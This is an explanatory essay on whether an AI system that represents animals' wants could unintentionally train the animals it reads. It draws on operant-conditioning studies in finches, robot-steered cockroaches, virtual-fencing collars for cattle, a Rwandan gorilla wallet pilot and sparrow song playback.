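# Could an AI that speaks for animals train them to want what is convenient?

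## What would an AI advocate for animals do, and how could it change their signals?

An AI advocate for animals is a system that works out what animals want from their sounds, movements and choices, and tells the people who make decisions about those animals. The idea draws on machine decoding of animal calls and on proposals to give animals some form of representation in law or finance. Both mostly treat the problem as correctly identifying a want the animal already has. But an advocate that works with the same animals every day also affects them. What it detects determines whether a gate opens, food arrives or a loudspeaker plays a call, and the animals learn from these results.

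Imagine a dairy barn with a door onto pasture. Collars, cameras and microphones record where each of 80 cows stands and when she calls, and every morning software reports to the farmer how many cows want to go out. The farmer opens the door when the number passes 40. In the first week it is usually around 60, because most of the herd crowds the door and calls. The crowd gets in the way of the cleaning machine, so a technician sets an automatic feeder to drop a little grain for cows that stand clear of the door. Within a month the count has fallen to 35, so the door stays shut. The cows that still call get nothing for it, and some of them give up too. By the tenth week the software reports that nine cows want to go out, and its count is accurate.

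The software here is an advocate, meaning a person or system that reports an animal's wants to those who decide about it and argues for those wants. This software makes only a weak argument, in the form of a number. The principal is the one on whose behalf an advocate acts. Here the principals are the cows, not the farmer who pays for the software or the company that runs it, though the software depends on both. A signal is any call, movement, choice or button press that someone reads as information about the animal, and an expressed preference is what the animal's signals or choices indicate that it wants. An interest is what is good for the animal, whether or not it signals for it. Interests and expressed preferences can differ even when no machine is involved, since a cow will eat enough grain to make herself ill.

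Signal shaping occurs when the party that reads an animal's signals causes them to change, whether or not it means to. This happened in the barn, although nobody set out to keep the cows indoors.

### How animals learn from an advocate

Most of the change in the animals' behavior in the barn comes from operant conditioning, which is learning in which the consequences of an act make it more or less frequent. A cow that gets grain when she stands by the feeder will stand there more often. The grain is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the act before it more frequent. Reinforcers are defined only by their effects, so if a farmhand's shouting makes a bored calf bang its gate more often, the shouting is a reinforcer, whatever the farmhand intended.

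Consequences can also discourage a behavior. *Flexible, Real-Time Shaping of Zebra Finch Vocal Learning* (2025), from Duke University, concerns male zebra finches, small songbirds that normally keep one highly consistent song for life. Adult males change even this song when it triggers bursts of white noise.

Extinction is the fading of a learned response once its reinforcer stops. A cow that learned to low at the door because the door used to open will low less, and eventually hardly at all, once it stays shut. Habituation looks similar, but it is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, as when crows stop taking off at the bang of a gas gun that has never hurt them. The difference matters to an advocate because extinction weakens what an animal does to get a result, while habituation weakens its reactions to events, including any sounds the advocate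 plays.

Playback means broadcasting recorded or synthetic animal sounds to animals, as when a biologist plays a rival's song in a robin's territory to see whether the robin attacks. A lure is food, sound or another attraction used to draw an animal to a place or get it to do something. At Bunbury in Western Australia, food from visitors draws wild dolphins, and QUT (2026) linked this feeding to lower reproduction and poorer survival of the young.

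An advocate can change animals' signals without controlling a feeder or a loudspeaker, if its readings lead to consequences for the animals. In the barn, the software could have only recorded the calls while the farmer opened and closed the door, and the calls there would still have faded once the door stopped opening. But if a biologist records wolves for ten years and publishes the results in a journal, the recordings bring the wolves no consequences they could learn from.

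### Three things that can change, and one that only looks like change

The fall from 60 cows to nine has several possible explanations, which some notation helps to distinguish. Suppose a cow values a morning on pasture at *p*, a morning in the barn at *b*, and the grain at *g*. Without grain, she goes out if *p* > *b*. If she gets grain for staying in, she goes out only if *p* > *b* + *g*.

An advocate can change the signal without changing the values *p* and *b*, so that the cow asks in a different way or stops asking. This can be harmless, even useful. Many pet dogs now press electronic buttons that play recorded words. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes research by Federico Rossano of the University of California San Diego in which dogs looked to the door when they heard "outside". A dog that presses that button instead of scratching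 at the door has a new signal for the same want. The change is bad when the cow's old signal has faded through extinction and she has no new one, because she still wants to go out and would walk through the door if someone left it open.

Changing the choice leaves the cow liking pasture as much as before, but *g* makes the barn more attractive, so she stays by the feeder even when the door is open. A report that she prefers to stay in is true, but it omits that she is choosing between the barn with grain and pasture without it. At least early on, she goes out again if the grain is removed.

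The want itself changes when *p* or *b* changes. A heifer that grows up entirely indoors may find an open field alarming and be slow to learn to graze, so *p* is low from the start. Removing the grain and opening the door would then make little difference. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it forms or changes in response to the options its holder has, and they disagree about how much weight such preferences deserve.

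These categories overlap. After months of grain, a cow may come to like the feeder end of the barn for its own sake. Her *b* has then risen, and a change in what she chooses has become a change in what she wants. Neither *p* nor *b* can be observed directly, and the software records fewer cows at the door in all three cases.

Misreading is a separate problem from signal shaping. The cow calls as she always did, but the software labels a hunger call "wants pasture" because its training recordings came from another herd. Better data and a better model can fix misreading, but not signal shaping. They may make shaping harder to notice, because a system that perfectly interpreted the cows' signals in the barn in week ten would report their shaped preferences accurately, and its reports would carry more authority.

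### How far decoding had come by late 2026

Machines could do parts of the job by then. Zebra finch calls are among the better understood. Julie Elie, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied them for more than a decade and helped to identify about 11 types, which carry information about hunger, danger, social conflict and the like. *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the finches in Elie's experiments were more likely to confuse calls with similar meanings than calls that merely sounded alike. Elie takes this as evidence that the birds mentally represent what the calls mean. The work won the 2026 Coller Dolittle Prize, an annual award for progress towards two-way communication with animals, which had not yet been achieved.

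That pattern of mistakes is a problem for software that sorts calls by their acoustics. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *מחקר ישראלי* (2026) that a study led by Tel Aviv University researchers found that even advanced models struggle to identify the meaning animals attach to sounds, since similar sounds can mean different things and different sounds can mean the same thing.

The work with dolphins is at an earlier stage. Laela Sayigh of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution is part of a team that has studied the bottlenose dolphins of Sarasota Bay, Florida, for decades and logged more than 250 signature whistles, which work roughly as names. Pilcher reports that the team then reviewed over a thousand hours of recordings and found that about half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins were not signature whistles. These included 20 new types that several dolphins shared. To find out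 what these types were for, the researchers played recordings underwater and watched the dolphins' reactions from drones. They have suggested that one common type works as an alarm and another as a sort of query.

Playback of this kind is the standard way to test a guess about meaning, but it also intervenes in the animals' communication. A dolphin that hears an alarm and then meets no danger has a little reason to trust alarms less, although a few trials may well be too few to matter.

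In other projects, researchers want the machine to supply the vocabulary. DolphinGemma is a language model for dolphin sounds from Google, Georgia Tech and the nonprofit Wild Dolphin Project. When the team asked it for dolphin-like sequences, about half the output was background ocean noise and the rest contained convincing clicks, whistles and burst pulses. Scientific American's *Google Is Training AI to Speak Dolphin* describes the plan for using it: two divers play an invented whistle while they hold or pass an object such as a toy, then watch whether the dolphins copy the whistle to ask for the object. Thea Taylor of the Sussex Dolphin Project, who is not involved, warned in the article that the researchers might train the dolphins without meaning to, and compared the result to a dog that sits for a reward. A dolphin that learned the whistle would have a new signal for a want it already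 had, but the experimenters would have chosen both the signal and the things it could ask for.

Machines can already exchange calls with zebra finches. In *Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches*, James, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 hours of vocal interactions between females and used AI to study the rules behind them. A related abstract, *Zebra finch females flexibly communicate with each other* by Chemla, Pietquin and Woolley, reports that aspects of the birds' vocal interaction weakened when the playback did not respond to them. So a finch's calling depends partly on whether it gets a response, and any AI advocate that talked to finches would control whether it responded.

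Several field biologists think the effort to talk to animals using AI has been oversold. *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (bdnews24, 2026) summarises the views they gave to The Guardian. Stephanie King, who co-leads dolphin research at Shark Bay for the University of Bristol, objects to talk of "cracking" or "decoding" a language, and notes that after decades of study scientists still know little about what dolphin sounds mean. The elephant researcher Joyce Poole called the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky" and thinks that understanding how elephants communicate is enough. Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews said that the hype is ahead of the science, and compared claims that decoding is a matter of "when" to past overreach that damaged the field's credibility. Pilcher, by contrast, thinks researchers are on the verge of meaningful conversation with animals.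 The sceptics seem to be right about translation, given how few calls anyone has firmly tied to a meaning.

Their doubts apply less to signal shaping, though, because shaping does not require translation. The barn software only needed to distinguish a cow at the door from a cow somewhere else. A dog trainer can teach "sit" without knowing what the word means to the dog. If anything, poor decoding makes an unwanted outcome more likely, because an advocate that controls the animals' food can still change what they do but is less likely to notice that it has.

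### Does any AI already act for animals?

Some products and plans come close to an AI advocate for animals. Gizmodo's *AI Is Deciphering Animal Speech* describes a patent filed by the Chinese search company Baidu for a system that would estimate a cat's emotional state from its sounds and other data, then express it in human language. César Rodríguez-Garavito of New York University told The Guardian that AI could eventually bring animals' perspectives into legal and policy decisions such as marine-protection rules, but warned that people could also use it to lure or manipulate animals. A pilot with mountain gorillas in Rwanda has gone furthest towards acting in an animal's name.

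The idea comes from a proposal for "interspecies money". In the version Brookings (2021) published, a central bank for other species would issue a digital currency, which animals would lend, invest and spend on services that improve their chances of survival. Tehanu, a Rwandan foundation led by the writer Jonathan Ledgard, tried a small part of this. Gilman and Rusagara report in *Interspecies Money Is Here* (2024) that a family of gorillas in Volcanoes National Park received a digital identity and a wallet in August 2024, with Tehanu as trustee. This is an insider's account, because Rusagara is a minister in the Rwandan government, which worked with Tehanu on the payment.

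*Tehanu Uses Generative AI to Redefine Conservation and Species Protection* (2025), from Adastra, the contractor that built the pilot's system, describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, ranked what mountain gorillas need, using academic papers, ranger reports and ecological measurements. The ranking took 13 minutes, against 24 hours for human experts, and put more weight on security and digestive health than earlier expert studies had. A separate image model recognised individual gorillas with 93% accuracy. Local people received a small payment by mobile phone once the system had verified that they had done something useful, such as removing a trap or monitoring habitat. Descriptions of the pilot tend to overstate the AI's role by making the gorillas sound like customers. Gilman and Rusagara write of services that a gorilla "requests through its trustee",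 and The New Times' *Rwanda deploys AI to boost gorilla conservation* describes a platform that should let the apes pay for rangers to remove snares.

So the model summarised what humans had written about gorillas. None of these accounts describes a gorilla's call, gesture or choice triggering a payment, and a gorilla that wanted something specific had no way to ask for it. The animals may well have benefited, since fewer snares are good for gorillas whatever they signal. But because the pilot gave them no signal to learn, it offers no evidence for or against signal shaping.

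It does raise the question of whether the advocate was right. Adastra's first account said the model was about as precise as human experts. Adastra's *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025) claims that the AI was better than scientists at working out what matters most to the gorillas, because it was free from human bias. That claim is hard to accept as it stands. The model was compared with expert assessments, and a disagreement between them doesn't show which is right. The model's material also came largely from human observers, who had already decided what was worth writing down.

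The payments deserve the most attention if the scheme grows. Gilman and Rusagara say the money passes largely from the animals to human service providers, and they regard this as the main justification for the idea. They list phones, sensors and extra security among the things a gorilla might buy, and call for safeguards to ensure that trustees act as responsible fiduciaries. In the pilot, the people being paid could not easily influence the ranking of needs, because it came from published research and field records. Ledgard's team hopes to move to real-time data on what a species needs. People who live beside the animals, and earn more when the animals appear to need certain services, would then be well placed to affect the behaviour that the system monitors.

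As of late 2026, the barn is still imaginary, and nobody appears to have built an AI that both answers animals and represents them. The machines that exchange calls with finches do so for research and don't advocate for the birds. Tehanu's system acts in the gorillas' name but does not respond to them. So there is no recorded case of an AI advocate training the animals it represents, on purpose or by accident, and any estimate of how often it would happen is guesswork. How animals learn from machines is much better documented, because psychologists have used machines to feed animals for most of a century.

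## Can a machine that reads an animal's behaviour also train it?

In the 1930s, the psychologist B. F. Skinner built chambers in which a rat pressed a lever to get a pellet of food. The machine could detect only that one act. Software can now detect one syllable in the middle of a song, or the direction in which a cow is walking, and trigger a consequence within a second or two. An AI advocate would need the same kind of software to interpret the behaviour of the animals it speaks for.

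### Finches that sang for a film

Male Bengalese finches sing strings of short sounds called syllables, and many of them repeat one syllable several times in a row. Each male has his own fairly stable song. Kawaji, Fujibayashi and Abe (2024), in *Goal-directed and flexible modulation of syllable sequence within birdsong*, tested whether a male would change the make-up of his song to get a response from another bird.

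The researchers first built a decoder for each finch. A program cut thousands of recordings of the bird's songs into syllables, sorted these into 10 to 20 groups by their acoustic shape and gave each group a letter. A neural network then learned to label incoming sounds with these letters. It could trigger a response 109 milliseconds after a song ended, which is faster than zebra finches answer each other's calls. The decoder's letters agreed with those of another program, TweetyNet, about 98% of the time, compared with 72% for four experienced human annotators. That comparison favours the decoder, because TweetyNet had learned from the decoder's labels. For training, though, consistency matters more than correctness, because a bird can learn a rule as long as the program applies it the same way every time.

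Each bird lived alone in a soundproof box with a small screen beside the cage. The researchers chose a syllable that he tended to repeat and set a threshold number of repetitions that his songs seldom reached. For six of the birds, the thresholds ranged from 3 to 11 repetitions, and before training only 1.5% to 7.7% of their songs exceeded them. When a song reached the threshold, the screen showed a silent film of another Bengalese finch moving into view and out again. The researchers delayed the film by two seconds to make it resemble a natural reply. Because it came only after the song had ended, a bird could not keep repeating the syllable until the film appeared.

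The nine birds trained in this way began to repeat the syllable more. Five birds that saw no films did not, and neither did five that earned a film of a moving circle about the size and colour of the finch. So the reinforcer was the sight of another bird, not just movement on the screen.

The films might merely have excited the birds, and excitement might have lengthened their songs. To check, the researchers took five trained birds and, for three days, added a free film every minute on top of any they earned. Repetitions fell. Excitement should have kept them high, whereas a bird that gets plenty of company for nothing has less reason to sing for it. Repetitions also fell over three-day spells without any films. (Comparison groups and changes of reward like these could also help to show whether an advocate had trained its animals.)

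The birds could also learn when singing would be rewarded. The researchers put a green or yellow frame on the screen, one colour when films were available and the other when they were not. Then they stopped the films and changed only the colour. Five birds still repeated the syllable more under the reward colour, and they adjusted within ten minutes of a change. The difference shrank over a day, as the reward colour kept appearing without films.

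The rest of the song hardly changed. In one bird, a third "c" became 1.3 times as likely to follow two others, while the other common transitions barely changed. In three trained birds, the pattern of three-syllable sequences after training had a correlation of 0.79 with the pattern before. The correlation in untrained birds was 0.72, a difference well within chance. Comparing whole songs from before and after would have shown no more change in the trained birds than in the untrained ones.

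The films had limits. One bird learned to favour either of two short phrases, depending on which earned a film, but only when both normally occurred in similar contexts in his song. He failed with a pair that occurred in different contexts, and a second bird showed the same pattern. In six trained birds, the researchers damaged Area X, a brain region involved in song learning. The number of repetitions then dropped to its old level and no longer changed with the reward.

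An isolated finch presumably wants company both before and after such training. The training taught him to express that want with a new signal, which the experimenters chose. This did no obvious harm here. But if the repeated syllable had been an alarm call, and an advocate had counted alarm calls to report how often the birds felt threatened, the count would have gone up because the birds liked the films.

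### Moving a song's pitch with noise

Noise can also shift the pitch of a single syllable in a zebra finch's song up or down, as chosen. The pitch varies slightly from one rendition to the next. A program measures it and, if it is on the wrong side of a threshold, plays a short, loud burst of white noise while the bird is still singing. Over some days, the pitch moves towards the side that avoids the noise.

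In *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reset the threshold every night according to that day's pitch, so that a bird that had mostly escaped the noise would start to trigger it again. All 18 birds shifted their pitch away from the noise, up or down depending on which side the researchers penalised. An advocate that adjusted its own threshold this way could move a signal a long way without any one day's change looking unusual.

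They also modelled how the birds learn. In the model, the pitch of a given rendition, *p*ₜ, is a sum of three parts:

*p*ₜ = *V*ₜ + *b*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

*V*ₜ covers everything that the noise does not affect, such as the song the bird learned when young and the regular drift of his pitch over the day. *ε*ₜ is random variation that he can learn from, and *b*ₜ is the shift he has learned so far. That shift changes with each rendition:

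*b*ₜ = (1 − *δ*)*b*ₜ₋₁ + *αR*ₜ₋₁*ε*ₜ₋₁

Here *R* is the reward, which depends on whether the noise played, and *α* is the speed of learning. If a slightly higher note doesn't trigger the noise, *b* moves up a little. *δ* is a leak that pulls the song back towards its original pitch. This pull grows with the shift, so it eventually balances the learning and the pitch stops moving.

The split between *V* and *b* explains why nine of the 18 birds set off more noise in the evening than in the morning. Their normal daily drift carried them towards the penalised pitches, and their escape from the noise showed only when measured over whole days. An observer who watched one of these birds for a single day could have concluded that he was trying to hear the noise. A simpler model without the daily drift and other fluctuations underestimated how far the birds would move. On a scale where 0 is the first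 day's threshold and 1 the last day's, the birds ended at 0.89, the full model at 0.86 and the simpler one at 0.63.

*Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* (Zai, Stepien and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 birds still had 91% of their pitch shift in the first two hours after the noise stopped. By the fifth day, after singing the song about 11,000 more times, they had lost nearly all of it. Eight birds that the researchers muted for about five days still had 89% of the shift when they could sing again, so time alone did not bring the old pitch back. Ten birds that the researchers deafened straight after the training still had half of the shift on the fifth day. It seems that a zebra finch has to sing, and hear himself singing wrongly, before he can fully return to the song he learned in youth.

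The original signal survived the training, which is mildly good news. It is unclear how far this carries over to other animals. Cattle don't learn their calls from a tutor, and an animal that has stopped calling gets no practice. These experiments show how precisely a program can shift a signal, but they don't show it falsifying a request, because nobody reads a want from the pitch of one syllable.

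Birds trained with noise do not necessarily go quiet, so silence may not be a reliable warning. In *Undirected singing rate as a non-invasive tool for welfare monitoring*, Yamahachi, Zai and colleagues (2020) found no significant drop in singing among 26 male zebra finches, either in the first hour of noise or over the whole period. On the first day of noise, the birds sang 1.01 times as much as on the day before, on average. Yet most birds do learn from the noise. In a larger group of 51, 40 shifted their song away from the version that triggered it, nine did not shift and two sang more of that version.

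The same researchers found that singing does fall after other kinds of treatment. It dropped to 54% of its usual level the day after brain surgery, and to 22% in the first day after they tethered birds to a cable. They propose using the amount of singing to measure welfare, and it looks useful for detecting acute stress. The steady singing under noise probably means that bursts at that volume (about 85 decibels) did not distress the birds much. A monitor designed to detect distress, or animals falling silent, would therefore miss this kind of training.

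### Avoiding a sound in song and seeking it on a perch

*Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg, 2018) gives a good reason not to conclude that a bird dislikes a noise just because it changes its song to escape the noise.

Researchers let five zebra finches choose between two perches. Landing on one of them triggered a 75-millisecond burst of sound, which repeated about twice a second for as long as the bird stayed. The birds spent 86% of their time on that perch, and when the researchers moved the sound to the other perch, the birds followed it and spent 93% of their time there. The researchers then played the same sound whenever a bird sang a chosen syllable at too low a pitch. All five birds in that test raised the syllable's pitch by about 9 hertz a day, which helped them avoid the sound, even though birds had chosen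 the perch that played it.

A flashing strobe light had the opposite effects. Birds avoided a perch that triggered it, but they did not change their song when the flashes depended on the pitch of a syllable. The birds preferred the noisy perch even while singing, so singing did not simply make the noise unpleasant.

Murdoch and colleagues conclude that separate brain systems learn from different kinds of consequence. The song system compares what the bird hears with the song it should produce, and registers the burst of noise as an error. The system that controls where the bird goes may treat noise as a sign of company, since silence can mean isolation and more danger from predators. An advocate that looked only at song would ask the keeper to remove the loudspeaker, while one that looked only at perches would ask for another. Both requests would rest on real, repeatable behaviour. The bird's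 choice of perch seems the better guide to what it likes, but that assumes liking is one thing.

*Sensory substitution reveals a manipulation bias* (Zai, Cavé-Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes a related experiment in which the lights went off for a fraction of a second when a syllable of a bird's song crossed a pitch threshold. Hearing birds shifted their pitch slightly to avoid this. Nine of ten deaf birds shifted theirs so that the lights went off more often. A liking for darkness does not explain this, because two deaf birds also changed pitch to get brief flashes of light. When the lights went off at random, regardless of pitch, another two deaf birds cut their singing roughly in half.

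The researchers think the birds have a drive to affect their surroundings, and that a deaf bird, who cannot hear his song, values the flicker because he controls it. This explanation is tentative because only two birds took part in each follow-up test. If it is right, an animal in a dull enclosure might press an advocate's button often because doing so has an effect, and the advocate would report a strong desire for whatever the button delivers.

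### Robots that changed a group's choice

The finch experiments mostly changed signals. A machine can also change what animals choose, possibly without teaching them anything. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues did this with four small robots (*Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, 2007).

American cockroaches like to rest in the dark and in company. In the experiment, 16 of them spent three hours in a round arena one metre across, with two shelters made of plastic discs covered in red film. Either shelter could hold the whole group. In other trials, 12 cockroaches shared the arena with four robots. Cockroaches recognise each other largely by scent and touch, so each robot carried filter paper soaked in the waxy compounds that coat a cockroach's body, at the concentration found on a live insect. The robots wandered, rested under shelters and stayed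 longer where others had gathered, much as cockroaches do.

The researchers first checked whether the cockroaches would accept the robots. When the mixed groups had two equally dark shelters, they clearly settled under one of them in 28 of 30 trials, and on average 75% of the cockroaches and 85% of the robots ended up there.

The researchers then made one shelter lighter than the other and programmed the robots to prefer it. Groups without robots made a clear choice in 22 of 30 trials, and chose the lighter shelter 27% of the time. Groups with robots chose it 61% of the time. In the remaining 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter.

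The researchers' model shows what the robots altered. A cockroach leaves shelter *i* at the rate

*Q*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ / (1 + *ρ*[(*x*ᵢ + *βr*ᵢ) / *S*ᵢ]ⁿ)

where *x*ᵢ is the number of cockroaches in the shelter, *r*ᵢ the number of robots and *S*ᵢ the number of insects it can hold. *β* measures how strongly a robot influences a cockroach, and *ρ* and *n* set how much company matters. The insects' own preference for darkness is in *θ*ᵢ, which is lower for the darker shelter, so a lone cockroach stays there longer. The more companions it has, the longer it stays, and a small early majority can therefore grow until nearly the whole group is in one place. The robots increased *r* in the lighter shelter and left *θ* alone.

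This resembles the grain in the barn, which made staying indoors more attractive without making pasture any worse. Each cockroach took part only once, for three hours, and the model does not require it to have learned anything. An advocate that counted how many were in each shelter would correctly report that the group at the time, robots included, preferred the lighter one, even though the cockroaches on their own did not.

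Four robots among 12 cockroaches is one for every three animals. At that ratio, a herd of 80 cows would need about 27 robots. There is little work on other species. The review *Constructing living buildings* describes a project called ASSISI, whose robots first learned the behaviour of fish or honeybees and then steered the groups. According to *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research*, joint experiments by biologists and roboticists on groups of animals are rare and usually involve one robot or very few. Loudspeakers are a cheaper way than robots to provide company, and researchers have used them to teach songs to wild birds.

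### Collars that train cattle

Virtual fencing has brought this kind of training from the laboratory to farms. The farmer draws a boundary on a map, and each animal wears a collar that tracks its position by satellite. As *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle* explains, the collar calculates the animal's location, path and speed relative to the boundary. If the animal comes too close, the collar plays a warning sound, and if the animal doesn't stop or turn, the collar gives it a mild electric pulse. The cow learns that the sound comes before the pulse and that turning back when she hears it prevents the pulse.

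Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, followed 171 beef cattle through 12 days of this training on a farm in eastern Germany. The cattle were used to ordinary electric fences but had never encountered a virtual one. They first wore the collars switched off for four weeks. Once switched on, a collar played a rising 2.5-second tone when the animal came near the boundary. If the animal kept going, the collar gave it an 800-volt pulse lasting less than a second. If the animal ignored three pairs of tone and pulse, the system classed it as escaped and gave no more until it came back.

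On the first day the virtual line ran five metres inside a real electric fence, so the animals could see a barrier just beyond where the tone began. For the next two days it ran 50 metres from the fence, and only the collar guided them. The researchers then moved the line to the opposite side of the paddock so that the cattle would learn to respond to the tone wherever it occurred instead of avoiding one patch of ground. Later stages used other sides and combinations of sides.

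The usual measure of learning is the success ratio, the share of tones that no pulse follows:

success ratio = (tones − pulses) / tones

The herd's average rose from 0.50 on the first day to 0.83 on the last. The collars gave 3,817 tones and 1,544 pulses, or about 22 tones and nine pulses per animal. Eighteen animals crossed the line on the second day, 18 on the third, one on the fourth and none after that. The animals varied a lot. One received 101 tones but only 11 pulses, while four received neither in 12 days.

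Those four show a weakness in the data. A cow that never goes near the boundary might have no interest in what is beyond it, or she might have watched other cows jump and decided to stay away. Her position record looks the same in both cases. Pinto and colleagues think that cattle in large herds do learn from one another in this way. The researchers acknowledge a version of the problem: a high success ratio does not distinguish a cow that understands the tone from one that avoids the whole area. They therefore also report a "confidence ratio", which multiplies the success ratio by the number of tones the animal has answered correctly, up to 20, and divides by 20, so a cow scores well only if she keeps approaching the line and turning back.

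On the sixth day somebody accidentally put feed close to the boundary. More cattle approached the boundary, and the success ratio fell to 0.56. As far as anyone can tell, the animals still knew what the tone meant but wanted the feed more than they wanted to avoid the pulse.

*Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* (2025), a study of 32 dairy cows, shows more clearly what the training changes. Pulses fell from between 1.4 and 2.0 per cow per day during training to 0.18 in the fourth week after it, and the success ratio rose from 0.66 to at least 0.93. Warnings did not fall in the same way. Cows that moved to a new plot every day heard 8.9 tones a day during training and 14.1 in the fourth week after it. They were walking up to the line more often than before and turning around when the collar sounded, most likely because they still wanted the fresh grass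 on the other side. Someone who saw only the pulses, or only that the cows stayed in, could easily think they had stopped wanting it.

None of this makes virtual fencing cruel. Pinto and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no link between the technology and worse welfare, and strong reactions such as jumping or bucking were rare in their own herd and became rarer after the third day. Virtual fencing also works as a way of controlling where animals go. *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland*, a 2025 study, reports that the fence contained the cattle more than 99% of the time, with few warnings or pulses in the later stages. *Virtual fencing delivers 99pc sheep, 96pc cattle compliance in US grazing trial* (Nason, 2026) reports compliance of 96% for cattle and 99% for sheep in a year-long trial.

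By late 2026 the collars were spreading quickly, and Newman (2026), in *The virtual fencing gold rush*, written for the Montana Cattlemen's Association, described the spread as still accelerating. Public bodies in the United States were supporting it. Western Livestock Journal's *Halter, BLM partner on virtual fencing* (2026) reports a partnership between the collar company Halter and the Bureau of Land Management on virtual fencing for federal grazing land, and Gethin (2026), in *Colorado offers $2.6m to support virtual fencing and adaptive grazing*, describes state grants for ranchers who adopt it. Daily (2026), in *Beyond cattle*, reports that another company, Monil, was bringing out a collar for American sheep.

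Nofence, the Norwegian company that pioneered virtual fencing, launched a collar called the N3 in September 2026 (AgriNews, *Nofence launches N3 cattle collar and livestock management platform*, 2026). According to Morrison (2026), in *Nofence bets on precision livestock management with launch of N3 cattle collar*, it combines grazing management with monitoring of health and reproduction in one app. The same collar therefore trains a cow where not to walk and collects data on how she is doing. A farmer who wanted to use those data to learn which pasture she prefers would first have to allow for every boundary the collar had taught her to respect.

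## What do playback, food and human company do to wild animals?

Biologists, birdwatchers and tourists have changed how wild animals call, where they go and how they raise their young, often without meaning to. This happened even though wild animals hear each other, find their own food and can leave, unlike a finch in a soundproof box, which hears and sees only what the experimenters choose. Some cases went on for decades, long enough to give an idea of which changes last.

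### Sparrows that learned songs from loudspeakers

A male Savannah sparrow learns one short song in his first year and uses it to attract mates and defend his territory. Biologists have recorded these songs since the 1980s on Kent Island, off the Atlantic coast of Canada, where many of the young return to breed after their first migration. In *Wild Birds Learn Songs from Experimental Vocal Tutors* (2018), Mennill, Doucet and colleagues tested whether young males there would learn songs from loudspeakers.

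The researchers took recordings of Savannah sparrows from at least 2,000 kilometres away and picked songs with notes that nobody had recorded on the island in three decades. They made some songs more distinctive by copying a note or pasting one in from another bird. They put 40 loudspeakers at the edges of the birds' territories and played the songs about as loudly as a live sparrow sings. Light sensors switched the speakers on at dawn and off at dusk. Each simulated male sang 180 songs an hour at the start and end of the day and 72 an hour in between, as many as the most vocal real males sing in spring. Some territory owners at first perched on a speaker and sang back at it, but calmed down once the researchers moved it a few metres along the boundary.

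The team did this with each year's young for five years in a row. Thirty males grew up to sing songs that matched the broadcasts. Four more learned the new phrases from some of those 30, not from the speakers, which had stopped playing them long before the four hatched.

Young sparrows copied songs from a speaker even though they got no food or film of another bird for doing so, and no noise punished them for singing something else. An advocate could therefore shape young animals' signals without rewarding them, just by playing calls nearby to find out what the calls mean.

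In the last three years of the experiment, the researchers also varied when they played each song. They broadcast a third of the songs only in the birds' first summer, for about 91 days, a third only in the following spring, for about 44 days, and a third in both seasons. Of the 21 birds that learned a broadcast song in those years, 19 picked one played in both seasons, two picked one played only in summer, and none picked one played only in spring. If only the number of days had mattered, about half would have picked a song from both seasons. Young sparrows probably memorise several songs in their first summer and keep one that they hear again when they return. Several birds sang more than one song that spring, but they dropped all except one within two weeks. After that, a male kept the same song for life, even when the speakers fell silent or played something new.

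Exposure did not fully determine which songs the birds learned. Of the males that the researchers had ringed as nestlings, 54 came back to breed, and 18 of them sang a broadcast song. The speakers had produced at least 234 songs for every 202 from live males, so about 29 of the 54 would have learned from a speaker if birds learned in proportion to what they heard. Four birds tried out a broadcast song in the spring and then settled on a local one. In four of the six families with more than one returning son, one brother sang a local song and at least one other sang a broadcast song. Living closer to a speaker made no measurable difference.

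The learners were also a small minority of the population. *Cumulative cultural evolution and mechanisms for cultural selection in wild bird songs* puts the population at 350 to 500 breeding males on Kent Island and two neighboring islands.

The new songs did not visibly harm the birds. The ringed males that sang them lived for 2.6 years on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. All the birds that learned the songs held territories, and all but one found a mate. Mennill and colleagues chose a common species and used sparrow songs that were only slightly altered, and they urged other researchers to consider the ethics before trying this with small populations or artificial sounds. They also relied on the sea to keep the songs on the island. On the mainland, a variant of the white-throated sparrow's song that arose in the northern Rocky Mountains some time after 1960 had spread over most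 of North America by 2021 (Williams, 2021, *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations*).

Williams also shows why the Kent Island experiment needed its old recordings. Between 1982 and 2010, the island's males replaced one cluster of high notes with a series of clicks, without any playback. The researchers could tell their own influence from changes like this only because they had an archive and had played deliberately foreign notes. An advocate that started recording and broadcasting on the same day would have no archive and no foreign notes.

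### Honeyeaters that needed a live teacher

The regent honeyeater is an Australian songbird with fewer than 250 individuals left in the wild. Zoos breed the birds for release, but most released birds never establish a breeding territory or pair with a wild bird. Their song may be part of the problem. Zoos took the first nestlings from the wild in 1995, and since then keepers have moved each year's young males into shared aviaries during the months when they learn to sing. With no older wild birds to copy, the young males seem to have learned from each other, and as adults they sang something like a juvenile's warble. So a routine way of housing young birds unintentionally changed the main signal of a whole captive population.

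In *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (2026), Appleby, Langmore and colleagues tried to bring back the "typical Blue Mountains" song, then the most common song where the zoos released birds. At the start, only two males in the zoos sang it, both from the wild.

In the first breeding season, one group of young males heard recordings of 25 wild males from sunrise to sunset, a group of 13 had one of the wild males as a live tutor, and a third group got no tutoring. No male in any group learned the wild song. In the second season, the team tried smaller groups. Recordings alone failed again, even though the team played them twice as often. But eight young males that lived in groups of four, each with one wild tutor and the recordings, learned songs that were statistically indistinguishable from the wild song. In the third season, four of these pupils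 became tutors, and young males in small groups learned from live birds without recordings. By the end, 32 males, or 42% of the zoos' male population, sang the wild song.

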